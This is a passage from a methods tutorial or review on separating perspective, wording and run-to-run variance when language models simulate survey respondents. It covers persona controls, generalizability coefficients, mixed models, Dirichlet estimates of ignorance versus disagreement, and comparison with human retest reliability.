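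But a model that can see its earlier answers may follow them. Suppose the undecided respondent, who says "yes" with probability 0.6, gets the same question in two wordings and half the time repeats the first answer. The two answers then agree 76% of the time instead of 52%. Half the gap between these rates is 0.12, so the paired-answer method would attribute half of the total variance of 0.24 to perspectives, even though there are no differences between perspectives.

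*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how earlier answers influence later ones in 22 open-weight models, using 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 topics. One pair was "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's own first answer and compared the odds of "yes" on the second question. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any change in the odds. Most of the effect depended on one direction in the model's internal activity that was common to all the topics. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model.

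An inserted answer can legitimately influence later answers because it is evidence about who is speaking. For example, someone who calls chess a sport may be less likely to call it a hobby. The experiment doesn't separate that inference from a habit of staying consistent, but it suggests a useful control, which is to choose the first answer at random. Any later agreement with that answer then can't come from a perspective the model was already representing. A study could also fix the first few answers and ask each remaining question in a separate run, so that the later answers can't influence one another.

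### Sampled openings

The third method extends this idea by having the model write an opening passage, such as a life story. The researcher then starts many independent runs from the saved text and asks one question in each. The answers share an opening but can't influence one another.

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced a version called Anthology. A model writes life stories from an open-ended prompt, and the researchers ask it demographic questions after each one. They use the answers to select a set of stories that matches a target population. *Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into a searchable database of stories that base models wrote in reply to questions from the American Voices Project, a US interview study.

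The selection step is useful for simulating a particular population, but it makes the perspective variance reflect the population the researcher chose, at least on the characteristics used for matching. Without selection, the variance reflects the mixture of perspectives that the model itself produces when stories are sampled freely.

A life story may also not determine how the person would answer a survey question. For example, an account of a career in nursing gives little indication of the nurse's views on bank regulation, so in separate runs the model may continue it as people with different views on banks. In one survey that Bang and colleagues simulated, Anthology's answers were only about 60% as reliable on repetition as people's. Openings also differ in topic and style, and these differences can change answers even when the openings express no opinion, as Kovač and colleagues found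 with encyclopedia paragraphs about music.

To estimate how much of the variance between life stories would arise from any change of text, the researcher can ask the same questions after passages of similar length that express no view, and calculate the variance between those passages in the same way. If the variance is 0.50 between life stories and 0.10 between irrelevant passages, perhaps a fifth of the apparent perspective variance comes from changing the text alone. Scrambled versions of the same stories can serve a similar purpose.

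Persona prompts need an equivalent control. Bang and colleagues replaced the political attributes they had added with hobbies and daily routines in the same format. The correlations between Qwen's answers then matched the human ones less closely (an error of 2.10 instead of 1.68), so the longer prompt alone did not explain the improvement from the political attributes.

### Two versions of every perspective

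The phrasing of a persona description can affect answers independently of the person described. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows that a study with only one version of each persona could badly mislead. Priest told two models to rewrite each of 1,000 complaints to US financial companies in the styles of 36 types of person, while preserving every fact. The types were defined by age, location, education and social status. A third model, Jev, then gave the probability of each of three outcomes: no action, a non-monetary remedy or a payment. It scored every text with the options in all six possible orders.

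| Source of variation in the probability of a payment, within a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| Persona effects specific to one set, mixed with differences in paraphrase | 39% |
| Option order and scoring noise | 12% |

With only one set of rewrites, the study could not have detected the difference between the rewriting models, and the two persona rows would have been combined into one. About three-quarters of the remaining variation would then have looked like the effect of a persona, but only about 4% of that apparent effect remained in the second set.

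Some of the 39% may be genuine, because one rewriting model could have conveyed a persona that the other did not. Each model wrote only one version per persona, so the study can't distinguish this from chance differences in wording. The rewrites also changed some facts. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites. One reported changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%.

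Priest's personas were writing styles for a model to judge, whereas a persona prompt tells the model whose views to give, so the proportions may be very different. The design is still worth copying, because if a researcher writes two or more independent descriptions of each perspective, description becomes a facet nested within perspective, and its variance no longer counts as disagreement.

### Items, wordings and settings

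A study of one controversy can use a single fixed item, but a study meant to generalize to other contested questions needs a random sample of them. A few items are unlikely to be enough, because the between-persona share varied so much across the 15 questions that Suchecki and Florès asked.

For each item, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm before data collection that they are equivalent. Near-identical wordings would hide the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Human surveys often give different wordings to different random groups of respondents, a design that *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) traces to the 1970s. A model, however, can answer every wording from every perspective in separate runs, so its earlier answers don't influence later ones.

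Sources disagree somewhat about what may vary between wordings. The tutorial suggests changing the model's role and the requested output format. In a study of perspectives, however, a new role could introduce a new perspective. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, requires a constant answer format, and one of its experiments shows why. Messing gave models multiple-choice questions with five versions of the instructions, one of which didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Many replies to that version broke off early. Counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the instructions from 2.7% to 70%.

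A study should separately check whether the order of the answer options affects the results. In Priest's study, Jev's preferred outcome was the same in all six orders for 85% of texts, but fully reversing the options produced noticeably higher scores than any other order. A five-point scale has only two sensible orders, ascending and descending, so a study can use both for every perspective and average the results.

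Estimating the run component requires at least two runs per cell. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) used neither repeated runs nor paraphrases, so its data can't show how far the differences between its personas would recur. For one-token answers, token probabilities make repeated runs unnecessary. Bang and colleagues read the probability of each answer option from two open models and used them to calculate the variance within each persona. They couldn't do this with GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model that gave them no token probabilities.

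This measurement is still needed at a low temperature, and lowering the temperature can distort the perspective variance. At a temperature near zero, one of the two leaning groups in the earlier example would always say "yes" and the other always "no". The perspective variance would rise from 0.09 to 0.25 and the overall share of "yes" would fall from 60% to 50%, even though what the model had learned was unchanged. A researcher should therefore choose the temperature in advance, report it, and repeat part of the study at another temperature if the setting can be changed.

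| Choice | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perspectives | Random if sampled from a larger set, fixed if the study includes all those of interest | Forty life stories stand for others, but a country's five main parties may be the whole set |
| Descriptions of a perspective | Random | Other descriptions would serve equally well |
| Items | Random for a general claim, fixed for a claim about particular questions | The claim determines what a new study could replace |
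| Wordings | Random | They stand for all equivalent wordings |
| Option orders | Fixed | Two orders cover the sensible possibilities |
| Runs | Random | Another run would draw a new answer |
| Model and temperature | Fixed | The result describes a particular model at a particular setting |

### A worked example

Consider one question with answers from 1 to 5. A researcher writes 5 equivalent wordings, samples 40 perspectives, and does 4 runs for each combination, making 800 calls. The variance components, invented for this example, are:

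| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Perspective, σ²(p) | 0.50 |
| Wording, σ²(w) | 0.05 |
| Perspective by wording, σ²(pw) | 0.15 |
| Run, σ²(r) | 0.30 |

With only one item, the perspective component includes the perspective-by-item interaction.

A cheaper study might use one wording and call the model once per perspective. The wording then shifts every answer by the same amount and adds nothing to the differences between them. The variance of the 40 answers would be, on average:

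0.50 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.95

Only 0.50 of this 0.95 is perspective variance, or 53%. The cheap study would report the whole 0.95 as disagreement between perspectives.

Averaging several answers from each perspective reduces the noise. The average of n independent deviations has 1/n of the variance of a single deviation. With n_w wordings and n_r runs per wording, each perspective has n_w separate perspective-by-wording deviations and n_w × n_r separate run deviations. The variance between the perspectives' averages is therefore:

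σ²(p) + σ²(pw) / n_w + σ²(r) / (n_w × n_r)

The generalizability coefficient is the proportion of this variance that comes from perspectives:

coefficient = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pw) / n_w + σ²(r) / (n_w × n_r)]

For the full design, the two noise terms are 0.15 / 5 = 0.03 and 0.30 / 20 = 0.015. The coefficient is 0.50 / 0.545, or 0.92.

| Wordings | Runs per wording | Calls per perspective | Coefficient |
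|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.96 |

For the same number of calls, adding wordings raises the coefficient more than repeating the same wordings, because each new wording also adds a run. With a single wording, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.50 / 0.65, or 0.77, however many times the researcher runs it.

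The coefficient concerns differences between perspectives. If the researcher also wants the absolute level of support, for instance to compare the model's average with a human one, any shift that wording causes across all perspectives also counts as error. Adding 0.05 / 5 to the denominator gives 0.90 for the full design and 0.50 for a single call. In practice, the two coefficients can differ much more. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, averaged scores from seven models that had rated company earnings calls on 13 measures. The averages ranked the calls with a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten measures, but their absolute levels were that reliable on only five.

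*How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies the same planning method to 120 English learners' written requests, which three models rate for appropriateness using four prompts and five runs. The data are simulated, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave. Reliability looked excellent across runs of a single prompt and model, at about 0.93, but fell to 0.74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. Five runs raised it only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

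The tutorial also built a bias into its simulated models, which gave higher scores to longer responses. Every model and prompt shared this bias, so it increased the apparent signal, and a high coefficient can't reveal it. The style of an opening passage could inflate the perspective variance in the same way, so even a reliable result still needs the irrelevant-opening control.

### How many perspectives?

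A coefficient of 0.92 means that the study can distinguish well between the 40 perspectives it sampled. The study's estimate of how much perspectives vary in general could still be imprecise, because another 40 might be more alike or more extreme.

If each perspective's average were known exactly and the averages were roughly normally distributed, the relative standard error of the estimated perspective variance would be:

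√(2 / (number of perspectives − 1))

With 40 perspectives, the relative standard error of the estimated variance between perspectives is √(2/39), or about 23%. A variance estimate of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.82. More runs and wordings can't reduce the standard error below 23%. The remaining noise in the 5-by-4 design raises it to 25%.

To reduce the error, the researcher needs more perspectives. The same 800 calls could cover 80 perspectives with two runs per wording, for an error of about 18%, or 160 perspectives with one run per wording, for an error of about 13%. The second option gives the best estimate of the perspective variance, but it can't separate run-to-run variance from the perspective-by-wording interaction. A researcher who needs all the variance components could use two runs per wording, or repeat only some of the perspective-wording combinations.

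The assumption of normality matters for opinions because a few extreme perspectives among many moderate ones would make the estimate less precise than the formula implies, while two equal camps would make it more precise. Resampling perspectives, each with all its answers, gives an interval that doesn't depend on this assumption, although it can still be unreliable when there are few perspectives.

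### Reading published decompositions

Published percentages can refer to different quantities. Messing analyzed 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three models as judges, five wordings of the judging instructions and eight runs. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the interaction between judge and response for 16.7%, and the wording by itself for less than 0.5%.

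These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's average score. Run-to-run noise was large for individual responses but nearly vanished after averaging over thousands of judgments. Averaging also greatly changes the shares in the worked example, because it divides the perspective variance by 40, the wording variance by 5, the interaction variance by 200 and the run variance by 800.

| Component | Share of variance in single answers | Share of variance in the overall average |
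|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 50% | 53% |
| Wording | 5% | 42% |
| Perspective by wording | 15% | 3% |
| Run | 30% | 2% |

The column for single answers is the relevant one for questions about a model's indecision or the views it represents. Someone who saw only the last column, for the average, might conclude that the model hardly varies between runs and is extremely sensitive to wording. That column is useful for budgeting. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. The complete design would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

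Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, reported shares of variance for single outputs. They used 10 prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Software scored each response for originality, and the researchers also counted the ideas.

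| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The same 12,000 responses gave a run share of about a tenth on one measure and a third on the other, so a model has no single level of randomness that applies across tasks. The prompt share combines the effects of wording and prompting strategy. Four of the ten prompts made minor changes such as a paraphrase or spelling errors, while five used different strategies, including a creative persona and a worked example. A researcher studying perspectives would have to put the two kinds of change in separate facets.

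Boustanifar and Mansouri used one prompt at a temperature of zero. They found that, on average, 34% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33% from some models giving higher scores in general, and 32% from models responding differently to particular transcripts, mixed with any noise. The agreed share ranged from 74% for sentiment to 4% for a count of specific words such as names and dates, even though the prompt gave an explicit rule for counting them. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used a larger design that crossed classroom transcripts, rating tasks, 16 models and several prompts. Their highest-order interaction is also mixed with noise, so its size doesn't measure how much the models vary between runs.

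Because results differ so much between tasks, Messing recommends a small pilot that includes all the main facets, followed by a projection for the full study.

### Estimating the components

With a complete, balanced design, a researcher can calculate the components by subtraction. In the worked example, the variance between runs of the same cell is 0.30, which estimates σ²(r). Each cell's average over four runs still contains 0.30 / 4, or 0.075, of run noise. After removing the average effects of perspective and wording, the cell averages have a variance of 0.225, and subtracting 0.075 leaves 0.15 for the interaction. The averages of the 40 perspectives have a variance of 0.545, and subtracting noise of 0.225 / 5, or 0.045, leaves 0.50 for perspectives.

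When some answers are missing, a linear mixed model is more convenient. It treats the effect of each perspective, wording and combination as a random draw, and estimates the variance of each set of draws. The usual method is restricted maximum likelihood, which allows for the fact that the overall mean is itself an estimate. In the R package lme4, the model for one item is:

`score ~ 1 + (1|perspective) + (1|wording) + (1|perspective:wording)`

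The residual variance is the run component. In the tutorial's simulated data, this approach and subtraction gave the same components to three decimal places, and deleting 3% of the ratings at random made almost no difference. Refusals are a bigger problem because they are rarely random. If a model refuses to answer as people with extreme views, the remaining data will understate the perspective variance, so the researcher should report refusals for each perspective.

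Ratings from 1 to 5 also violate some of the linear model's assumptions. The model assumes the same run variance for every persona, but a persona whose average is 4.9 has almost no room to vary, while one with an average of 3 can range widely. The tutorial recommends checking the result against an ordinal mixed model, which adds random effects for perspectives and wordings to the threshold approach described earlier. The probit version of this model sets the run variance on the unobserved scale to 1 and expresses the other components as multiples of it. Because this scale differs from the rating scale, the two models can be compared on the ratio of perspective to run variance but not on the raw components.

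The rate of identical answers is a poor substitute for either model. Suchecki and Florès found that GPT-5-mini repeated its answer 92.1% of the time when asked about interest in politics, but only 64.5% of the variance was between personas, because nearly all personas gave the same answer. Another question, with 11 answer options, asked whether immigrants make the country a better place to live. Only 48.0% of paired answers to it were identical, but 86.8% of the variance was between personas.

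A variance estimate is very uncertain when the facet has few levels. With five wordings, an estimated wording variance of 0.05 would have a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, even if the researcher knew each wording's average score exactly. The tutorial's four simulated prompts gave an estimate of 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Wordings are easy to add, but there may be only a few suitable models. In that case, the researcher can treat the models as fixed and limit the conclusion to them, or use a Bayesian analysis and specify in advance which variances are plausible.

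Subtraction can also produce a negative variance, usually because the true component is near zero and the noise estimate is too large. Mixed-model software normally reports zero instead. Priest set one negative estimate to zero, but it was too small to affect the results. Setting negative estimates to zero across many items can make perspectives appear to disagree when they don't, because positive errors remain while negative ones are removed. With 40 identical perspectives, two wordings, one run of each and the noise components from the worked example, the estimates would average about 0.03 after negative values are set to zero, although the true perspective variance is zero. A researcher who wants an average over items should therefore use the original estimates, including the negative ones.

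A large negative estimate suggests a fault in the design. For example, a model might avoid repeating its previous answer within a conversation, so that answers from the same conversation agree less often than answers from different conversations. The variance model assumes independent runs and can't represent that pattern.

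## Testing whether run-to-run variation is ignorance

The worked example had a run-to-run variance of 0.30 with the perspective, question and wording fixed. That figure measures how much the answers vary but doesn't explain why. Suppose a persona prompt describes a 45-year-old teacher, and the model, answering as that teacher, supports letting 16-year-olds vote in 60 of 100 runs. The model may lack a fact that would settle the matter, such as whether the teacher has campaigned for the change. It may be imitating human indecision, since the respondents in Bang and colleagues' comparison switched sides 8% of the time when they answered again ten days later. The question may be ambiguous, so that some runs answer it for local elections and others for national ones. Or the sampling settings may add noise, as a temperature above 1 does. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration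 in Large Language Models* (2025) treats variation between runs as a mixture of missing knowledge and irreducible uncertainty.

A model can also be ignorant when its answers don't vary at all. If it answers "yes" in all 100 runs although only half of such teachers agree, the run-to-run variance is zero but the model is still wrong about teachers. More runs would repeat the mistake, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the model, which for opinions means human answers.

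### Bringing in human answers

Lail considers a model that predicts how a pool of human annotators (people who rate or label items) would judge something. For numerical ratings, the uncertainty about one new human rating has three parts:

variance of a new rating = variance within annotators + variance between annotators + uncertainty about the population average

Within-annotator variance is how much one person's ratings of the same item would vary if they rated it repeatedly, and between-annotator variance is how much people's typical ratings differ. Collecting more ratings reduces uncertainty about the population average, but it doesn't reduce either variance.

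This equation does not include the model's run-to-run variance. A persona's answers might vary between runs because the model is imitating how one person's answers vary, or because it is uncertain what people like the persona think. To find out which, a researcher has to supply evidence and see whether the prediction improves.

### The Dirichlet model

When answers fall into categories, Lail uses entropy to measure the two human parts together. A Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability density to every possible split of the population across the categories, represents the uncertainty about the population. The method in effect treats the model's prediction as a small number of human labels the researcher already has.

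Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a population would say "yes", and its predictions have proved to be worth about five labels each. This worth is called the trust. The prediction then counts as 3 "yes" labels and 2 "no" labels. If the researcher asks 20 people and 12 say "yes", the totals become 15 and 10:

total for an answer = trust × predicted share + number of human labels

The estimated share of "yes" is 15 out of 25, which is still 60%, but five times as much evidence now supports it. To separate disagreement from ignorance, the method averages the entropy over all the population shares that remain plausible:

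expected disagreement = ψ(N + 1) − Σⱼ (aⱼ / N) ψ(aⱼ + 1)

Here aⱼ is the total for answer j, N is the sum of the totals, and ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number n, ψ(n + 1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, minus a constant that cancels out. With totals of 3 and 2, the formula gives 2.283 − 0.6 × 1.833 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.583, or 0.84 bits after dividing by the natural logarithm of 2. The ignorance is the entropy of the estimated shares minus this value.

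| | Prediction alone | After 20 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for "yes" and "no" | 3 and 2 | 15 and 10 |
| Entropy of the estimated shares | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected disagreement | 0.84 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Ignorance | 0.13 bits | 0.03 bits |

The total entropy is the same in both columns, so the researcher can't use it to tell whether they have learned anything. If 16 of the 20 people had said "no", the totals would be 7 for "yes" and 18 for "no", and the estimated share of "yes" would drop to 28%. Human labels can therefore correct a confident mistake that repeated runs wouldn't reveal.

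A regression on existing labels sets the trust for each item. Its inputs include how much the prediction changes between paraphrases, the model's stated confidence, and how closely the item resembles items that people have already labelled. The regression uses the weights that make the collected labels most probable, so trust is high where predictions have tended to match people. According to Lail, a few hundred labelled items are enough to fit it. Without human labels, the trust would have to be assumed, and the estimate of ignorance would depend on that assumption. For the same 60% prediction, raising the trust from 5 to 50 would lower the estimate from 0.13 bits to 0.01.

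### Tests on dice and on human disagreement

Lail's experiment used real rolls of three-sided dice in place of human labels. GPT-5.6 Terra received descriptions with four levels of detail, from no information to strong information, and Lail then revealed up to ten rolls per die. Estimated ignorance fell by nearly three-quarters as rolls were added, while estimated disagreement barely changed.

The estimates also tracked differences between individual dice. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the size of the actual error, but only 0.08 with the die's true entropy. Estimated disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the true entropy and −0.12 with the error.

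The same experiment shows that a model can give consistent predictions without knowing the answer. When the descriptions gave no information, the model predicted equal chances for the three faces, and its predictions under three paraphrases of the prompt differed by only about 0.0002. Its average error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2 (twice the total variation distance). With strong descriptions, its predictions agreed about as closely across paraphrases, but the error was 0.007. The model also stated higher confidence when it had less information, averaging 91 out of 100 with no information and 15 with strong information.

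Lail's other experiment used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The model's stated confidence averaged 90, but its predictions of the share of people choosing each answer were off by 0.458 on average, about three times the 0.158 expected from chance in the choice of annotators.

Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 labels per pair and used it to choose the 10% of pairs that most needed another label. The table shows the total error those extra labels removed across the chosen pairs, measured against labels Lail had set aside.

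| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy | 8.2 |

Ranking by entropy did no better than chance, which supports the case for separating ignorance from disagreement. The fitted trust was almost the same for every pair, at about five labels, so the ignorance estimate mostly reflected how many labels each pair already had, and counting labels worked about as well as the full method. The comparison of 15.0 with 8.2 was exploratory. The rule Lail had planned to test removed 12.7 units, and the 95% interval for its advantage over entropy ran from −2.2 to 9.4. Lail says that a decisive test needs items that differ in how familiar they are to the model and that also have many human labels, and that no public dataset offers both.

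### Tests for a study of opinions

A researcher can apply the same logic to the teacher's answers by changing one thing at a time, then repeating the runs and re-estimating the variance components.

Ambiguity makes varied answers hard to interpret, so it makes sense to deal with it first. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). An error detector that relied on the spread of sampled answers estimated a 74% chance of a mistake. In general, they found that the spread predicts errors well when a question has one meaning, but only weakly when it has several. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, likewise found that current uncertainty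 measures were close to random on ambiguous questions.

The remedy is to state the intended meaning, for example by asking only about national elections. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that clarification helps people too. After vague instructions for classifying political texts were rewritten, agreement among three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed better with the humans, but two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions. Variation that remains after a clarification may therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than uncertainty about the answer.

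Comparing a model's answers under different interpretations is a less reliable way to find ambiguity. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, describe two ways it can fail. A model that knows nothing about local elections may give the same guess for local and national ones, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Even a knowledgeable model can give the same answer under different interpretations of an ambiguous question. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

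To test how much this matters, Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On one dataset, switching from a larger to a smaller model of the same family lowered the score for detecting ambiguous questions by up to 4.2 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A method that counted and weighed the distinct interpretations without answering them scored 63.3 on average, compared with 60.9 for the best method that used answers. Both scores are low enough that people should still check survey questions for ambiguity.

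Once the meaning is clear, the researcher can add facts about the issue or details about the person, which should have different effects. If the teacher's 60/40 split comes from a missing fact, such as what happened in countries that lowered the voting age, giving that fact to every persona should reduce the run-to-run variance without necessarily increasing the differences between personas. Suppose instead that the description covers the two leaning groups from earlier, which say "yes" 90% and 30% of the time. Adding a detail that identifies the group should lower the run-to-run variance from 0.24 to 0.15 and raise the perspective variance from 0 to 0.09. The total stays at 0.24 because the detail only moves variance from one component to the other.

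The researcher again needs an unrelated passage of the same length as a control. Lail's dice results suggest that putting evidence in the prompt can work. When the model saw the rolls and revised its own predictions, the average error was 0.258, about the same as the 0.262 from the Dirichlet update.

Factual questions are also a useful control. A question such as "Marie Curie's country of birth?", which Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite as unambiguous, should produce almost no variation, so any that appears shows how much the settings and prompt contribute. Answers about an obscure fact may vary at first, but they should nearly stop varying once the prompt contains a passage with the answer. If they don't, the model isn't using the added information, and a null result on opinion questions would mean little. Factual questions also show how often the model gives the same wrong answer in every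 run.

| Change to the prompt or settings | Result | Likely explanation | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended meaning | Run-to-run variance falls | The question was ambiguous | The added words favor one answer |
| Add facts about the issue | Run-to-run variance falls and perspective variance doesn't rise | The model lacked knowledge | One-sided facts pushed every persona the same way |
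| Add details about the person | Run-to-run variance falls and perspective variance rises | The description covered several kinds of people | The details triggered a stereotype |
| Add all of these | Nothing changes | The model represents an undecided person | The information was irrelevant, or the model ignored it |
| Lower the temperature | Run-to-run variance falls | None, because this usually happens whatever the source | |

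A fall in variance never shows that the new answers are right, so the researcher still has to compare them with a known fact or with what real people said. If the token probabilities are available, calculating the variance they imply at a temperature of 1 is a better test for decoding noise than lowering the temperature. Any variance in the sampled answers above that amount comes from the decoding settings.

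### Comparing wordings and models

If a model's answers change between equivalent wordings, it has no stable answer for that perspective, but the instability may have nothing to do with the issue. Models can also be more sensitive than people to how a task is set up. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) compared designs for labelling tweets. The share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation across designs of 4.6 percentage points for models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. These comparisons are only approximate because the people and the models had different sets of designs. Asking about both categories together made people label fewer tweets offensive and models label more, so wording may not affect people the way it affects a model.

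Comparing models can reveal ignorance that testing a single model would miss, because models with different gaps in knowledge may make different mistakes. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), giving a model personas built from individual experts' writing and dissertations produced little variation in how it labelled text, whereas labels from different companies' models varied much more. The more three such models disagreed about a passage, the less accurate their majority label was. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of knowledge than disagreement is of ignorance, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

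Disagreement between models isn't always ignorance either. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three doctoral students label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn models give a text different labels. In the studies where the students agreed relatively well, this chance averaged 0.075 for texts on which all three students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguity in the texts or instructions, which would lead careful readers, human or machine, to disagree.

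### Does a model's uncertainty track human disagreement?

If a model's answers vary more from run to run on questions that divide people, sampling noise alone probably does not explain it. But this correlation does not prove that the model represents different views, because hard or ambiguous questions can both divide people and leave a model ignorant. For example, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models chose "uncertain" more often on legal questions where three human annotators disagreed.

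Variation across repeated runs of one model tends to correlate only weakly with human disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, with 40 answers per comment at temperatures from 0 to 1. The entropy of each model's answers correlated with the entropy of the human labels at only 0.20 to 0.24. Only three to five people had labelled each comment, so the human entropy figures were noisy. But a much smaller model trained on this collection of human labels reached 0.47, so the noise was not the only limit. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 improved the correlation for three models and left GPT-5.4-mini's at about 0.21.

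Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found a stronger relationship by reading token probabilities instead of sampling. They gave ten small models 2,998 questions from real opinion surveys. The best entropy measures correlated at 0.5 or more with human disagreement for every model. Part of this correlation may exist because the number of answer options varied, and more options allow more entropy in both people and models. More importantly, the models' ranking of the answers was almost unrelated to the human ranking, and their top choice matched the most popular human one only 27% to 43% of the time, when guessing would give about 26.5%.

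A model's predicted share for each label can correlate strongly with the human share just because the model chooses the majority's label. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, asked two 8-billion-parameter models to judge sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness and to state their confidence. They converted each answer into predicted shares, which correlated with the human ones at 0.20–0.66. Training on majority labels alone raised the correlations to 0.47–0.73, even though it pushed many predicted shares toward 0 or 1. Training on the human splits raised them further, to 0.70–0.79, and cut the average total variation distance from 0.22–0.42 to 0.13–0.17.

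Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on how well models estimate human disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of five sizes what share of annotators would apply a label, using five datasets on hate speech, emotions and chatbot preferences. They compared ordinary chat models with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning-trained models came closer to the human share in 18% of 50 comparisons. But asking a chat model to reason step by step improved its estimate in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the average gap between predicted and human shares on these divisive items across all datasets and model sizes.

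| Model | Without examples in the prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, immediate answer | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The differences are modest, and without examples the reasoning-trained models did slightly better than chat models that answered immediately. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that in 85% of cases the reasoning-trained model assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Ni and colleagues also cite separate evidence that this kind of reasoning makes models better at judging whether their own answers are correct, so a model can become better calibrated without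 becoming better at predicting where people disagree.

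## Comparing the model's spread with human disagreement

Human answers also vary for more than one reason. If researchers ask 1,000 people once whether the voting age should be 16, some of the variation reflects different views, and some comes from people who would have answered differently on another day. Suchecki and Florès cite a 1992 theory by Zaller and Feldman in which a survey answer is an average of the considerations that come to mind at that moment. On this theory, a person who answers twice is a little like a model run twice. The right human benchmark for a model's perspective variance is therefore the stable part of human disagreement, which a single survey can't isolate.

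### How much people change their answers

As with a model's perspectives, a second answer from each person isolates the stable part. The correlation between the two sets of answers is called the retest reliability. If the changes on the two occasions are independent and equally large, then:

retest reliability = stable variance / observed variance

Suppose the answers to one survey question have an observed variance of 1.00 and a retest reliability of 0.7. Then 0.70 of the variance is stable, and 0.30 comes from answers changing between occasions. A model with a perspective variance of 1.00 and no run-to-run variance would match the survey's total variance but overstate stable disagreement by 43%. A model with a perspective variance of 0.30 and a run-to-run variance of 0.70 would also match the total, but would reverse the survey's proportions of stable and changing variance.

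The 61.2% stable share that Ahn and colleagues measured corresponds to a reliability of about 0.61. Nearly all of the other 38.8% was noise specific to particular questions, and only 1.3 percentage points came from people giving generally higher or lower answers on one occasion.

The interval between the two surveys affects the result. People asked again after a few minutes may remember and repeat their first answer. Some will change their minds over two years, and the calculation treats that as noise. Bang and colleagues, who used intervals of ten days and two years for different surveys, therefore treat human retest reliability as a minimum.

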